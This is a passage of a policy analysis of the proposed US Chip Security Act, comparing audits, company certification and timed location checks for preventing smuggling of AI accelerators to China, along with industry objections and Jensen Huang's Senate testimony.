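If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement could take effect as late as the end of 2027 instead of late June. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers would move about 140,000 chips in those extra six months. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Commerce could still act sooner, because the deadlines are maximums.

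The March version sets an easier test than locating the chip. A fast enough reply from a chip to a server in Singapore can rule out mainland China without showing where the chip is. An inspector who finds empty racks knows the chips are gone but not whether they went to China.

Two qualifications could weaken the requirement further. Commerce would have to secure reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce therefore probably could not require techniques still in the laboratory, such as Tee and Happel's fingerprints, which were tested on 24 H200s, or sealed enclosures, which nobody has yet built around an accelerator.

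The committee's version also bans kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The ban would presumably cover schemes like the one in the flexHEG plan, where chips stop working unless their owners install regular updates. A smuggled chip would therefore keep working, and the law could at most help investigators discover that it was missing. This addresses part of China's complaint about the H20, though Chinese officials would still have to trust American companies to obey the ban.

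### What each option would prove

By March 2026, a "chip security mechanism" no longer had to be a feature of the chip. It could be something people do, such as visiting a datacenter. Rehman counts about four options in the committee's definition, and news coverage of the bill names three of them:

| Option | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | Which machines were at the approved site on the day of the visit | The host can prepare, and chips can leave afterwards |
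| Company certification | That a company vouches for all the chips it operates | The company is checking itself |
| Timed location check | How far the device holding the key could be from a server when it replied | Chips that are switched off or disconnected don't answer |

The news reports call the second option "company attestations". These come from a company's managers and, unlike the signed reports described earlier, don't require a chip's signature.

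Another draft of the bill, published by the House Rules Committee, limited certification to companies with headquarters in the United States and their subsidiaries. Commerce would also have to find that the company kept continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips. This would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own datacenter in Malaysia, since it has far more to lose from smuggling than it could gain. Megaspeed could not have used this option, and neither could a server maker, which gives up control when it sells the machines. American headquarters are a weak guarantee by themselves, though, since prosecutors allege that the co-founder of Supermicro, also an American company, helped to divert its servers.

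Rehman reads the text as letting Commerce pick the mechanism and requiring only one. The choice would have mattered in the Malaysian case that Grunewald and Fist retell. If the H100s stayed in Malaysia for six weeks before going on to China, one visit on a random day of the year would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding them there. A later visit would have found them missing, perhaps months after they reached China and after the shell company had closed. With daily timed checks, the chips would have stopped responding almost as soon as they left, and investigators could have started asking questions once any grace period for repairs ran out.

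Audits would also need far more inspectors than BIS has. If there were two million covered accelerators abroad, at an average of 1,000 per site, visiting each site once a year would take 2,000 visits. That is more than the total number of end-use checks BIS made each year in the early 2020s for all controlled products. Companies would probably have to pay private auditors, whose income would then depend on the firms they inspect.

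Commerce could demand more than one kind of evidence, because BIS can already attach conditions to export licences, but it could also accept weak evidence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If inventory software counts, a signed report from Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the law even though the customer had typed in the location. CSET's criteria would rule out such tools because they aren't secure enough. The quoted parts of the committee's text include no such test beyond the word "reliable", so Commerce would decide in its regulations how strong the evidence must be.

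Some supporters still describe the bill as if it required trackers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that every exported chip should be "tagged" to show which country it ends up in. This fits the May 2025 text better than the committee's version, which would allow an untagged chip if Commerce accepted an audit of the building.

### Visits that the host expects

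Rehman's main criticism is that the word "periodic" in the audit option does not clearly require random or short-notice visits like those nuclear inspectors make. An operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

The word also doesn't forbid surprise visits, and Commerce could require them when it writes the rules. Suppose a site's chips are missing for six months of the year. Each randomly timed visit has an even chance of missing the absence, so four visits would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). If the operator knows all four dates, the number of visits matters much less, because he can put something in the racks before each one.

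A requirement in the law itself would be harder for Commerce to drop later, but American officials would still need the owner's consent to visit, and often the host government's. Commerce could make consent to unannounced visits a condition of the licence, which would give it some leverage over a buyer who wants more chips.

The replicas in the Supermicro case raise a different problem. The company's August 2025 audit was an on-site visit, so a similar one could count as a "periodic on-site audit" unless the rules specified how to choose and test machines. The option also allows "inventories", which could mean little more than counting boxes and reading labels.

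### Who would have to report diversion

Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips would also have to notify BIS on learning of a problem. The original bill required this when the exporter obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with. The August 2025 amendment gave Commerce a year to put the duty into effect.

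This duty would complement the location checks. Grunewald and Fist argue that exporters currently benefit from knowing as little as possible. Under the bill, an exporter would have a reason to investigate if a chip stopped replying, and would have to report evidence that the chip had gone to China. However, an exporter that relied only on an annual audit might have nothing to report for most of the year.

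The reporting duty would also miss sellers who never needed authorisation. In the Houston case, Lenovo sold H100 boards to Hao Global for a supposed American user, so it had no export licence and probably would have had no duty to report. The boards would not have needed a security mechanism either, since that requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. A smuggler who buys chips in Texas and lies on the customs form is already breaking the law and will not add a tracker to comply with the bill. The bill would help in such a case only if manufacturers built location checks into every chip, including those sold in the United States.

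### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, says Nvidia told him privately that it could comply. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), that statement went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

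Nobody has run a mandatory location system for accelerators across many countries, so the association can fairly call it untested. But the separate parts exist. An H100 can already sign a message, companies routinely time replies over the internet, and Nvidia has released software that it promotes for locating chips. The harder questions concern older chips, disconnected datacenters and opponents who can extract keys, and "infeasible" is too general a word for such different problems.

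The disagreement matters legally because the bill lets Commerce require only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. If officials accept the association's view of timed checks, they could settle for audits or certifications. Foster's account would be poor evidence against that view because Nvidia did not confirm the account and put nothing in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds abroad is better evidence, although the company has not published how the software determines location.

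Each side also has money at stake. The association's members would pay for the checks and might lose customers, while some firms that support the bill sell location technology and would gain if the law required it. Tests by someone with no financial stake would be more useful than either side's statements.

Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a required location feature could compromise the systems that use the chips, both in the United States and in allied countries. This objection was strongest against the May 2025 text, which required a feature on every chip. Under the March version, Commerce could respond to a serious flaw by relying on inspections instead, but inspections would provide weaker evidence.

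A further objection is that tracking will reduce American companies' sales, because foreign buyers may refuse chips that report to the United States. Supporters can respond that good alternatives are scarce. In an earlier call to back the bill, FDD Action (2026) quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach 17 times by 2027. A buyer who switched to Huawei to avoid a location check would lose a lot of performance. The comparison is less relevant to buyers in Europe or the Gulf who could choose older chips, delay purchases or rent from someone else.

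A location check would distinguish a rented chip in Jakarta from a smuggled one in Shenzhen, but it was never meant to identify tenants. Critics add that location tracking would reveal little, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves Indonesia. Chinese companies can do this, but BIS's November 2026 rule deals with remote access separately.

### Huang before the Senate

Jensen Huang addressed tracking in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The statement did not mention the Chip Security Act.

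Under questioning, Huang said that some customers or countries might not accept the software (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This supports the argument about lost sales but weakens the case for leaving tracking to Nvidia. Customers who refuse a company's policy can buy from a less demanding supplier, whereas a legal requirement would also apply to AMD's chips. Huang also said that companies renting chips from Nvidia's customers were "not my customers", which made it difficult to know the end users.

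Huang's answers about Megaspeed illustrate what an audit can miss. According to a transcript published by Decoding Fox News (2026) in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Huang said that Nvidia had compared the inventory in Megaspeed's datacenters with what it had shipped, and had found no evidence to support the claims of diversion. When Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang replied that Nvidia was learning about them from the media and didn't know all of them.

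An audit of known sites cannot account for chips that went to an affiliate the auditor doesn't know about. Under the bill, an auditor would have to start from the licences and sales records of every related company, so someone would have to work out who owns whom. Timed checks start from a list of chips instead, so a chip bought through an unknown affiliate would still show up as not responding if the manufacturer had registered it.

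### In the defence bill

Congressional leaders plan to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In October 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

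Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. It was the first time he had signalled support, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed to attach three bills:

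- The Chip Security Act.
- The AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also targets remote access.
- The MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

By 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text. Both chambers would still have to pass it and the president sign it. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from a similar package in 2025 after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove it. The final wording could also differ from the March version on the points that matter most here, including the list of acceptable mechanisms, the deadline and whether audits must be unannounced.
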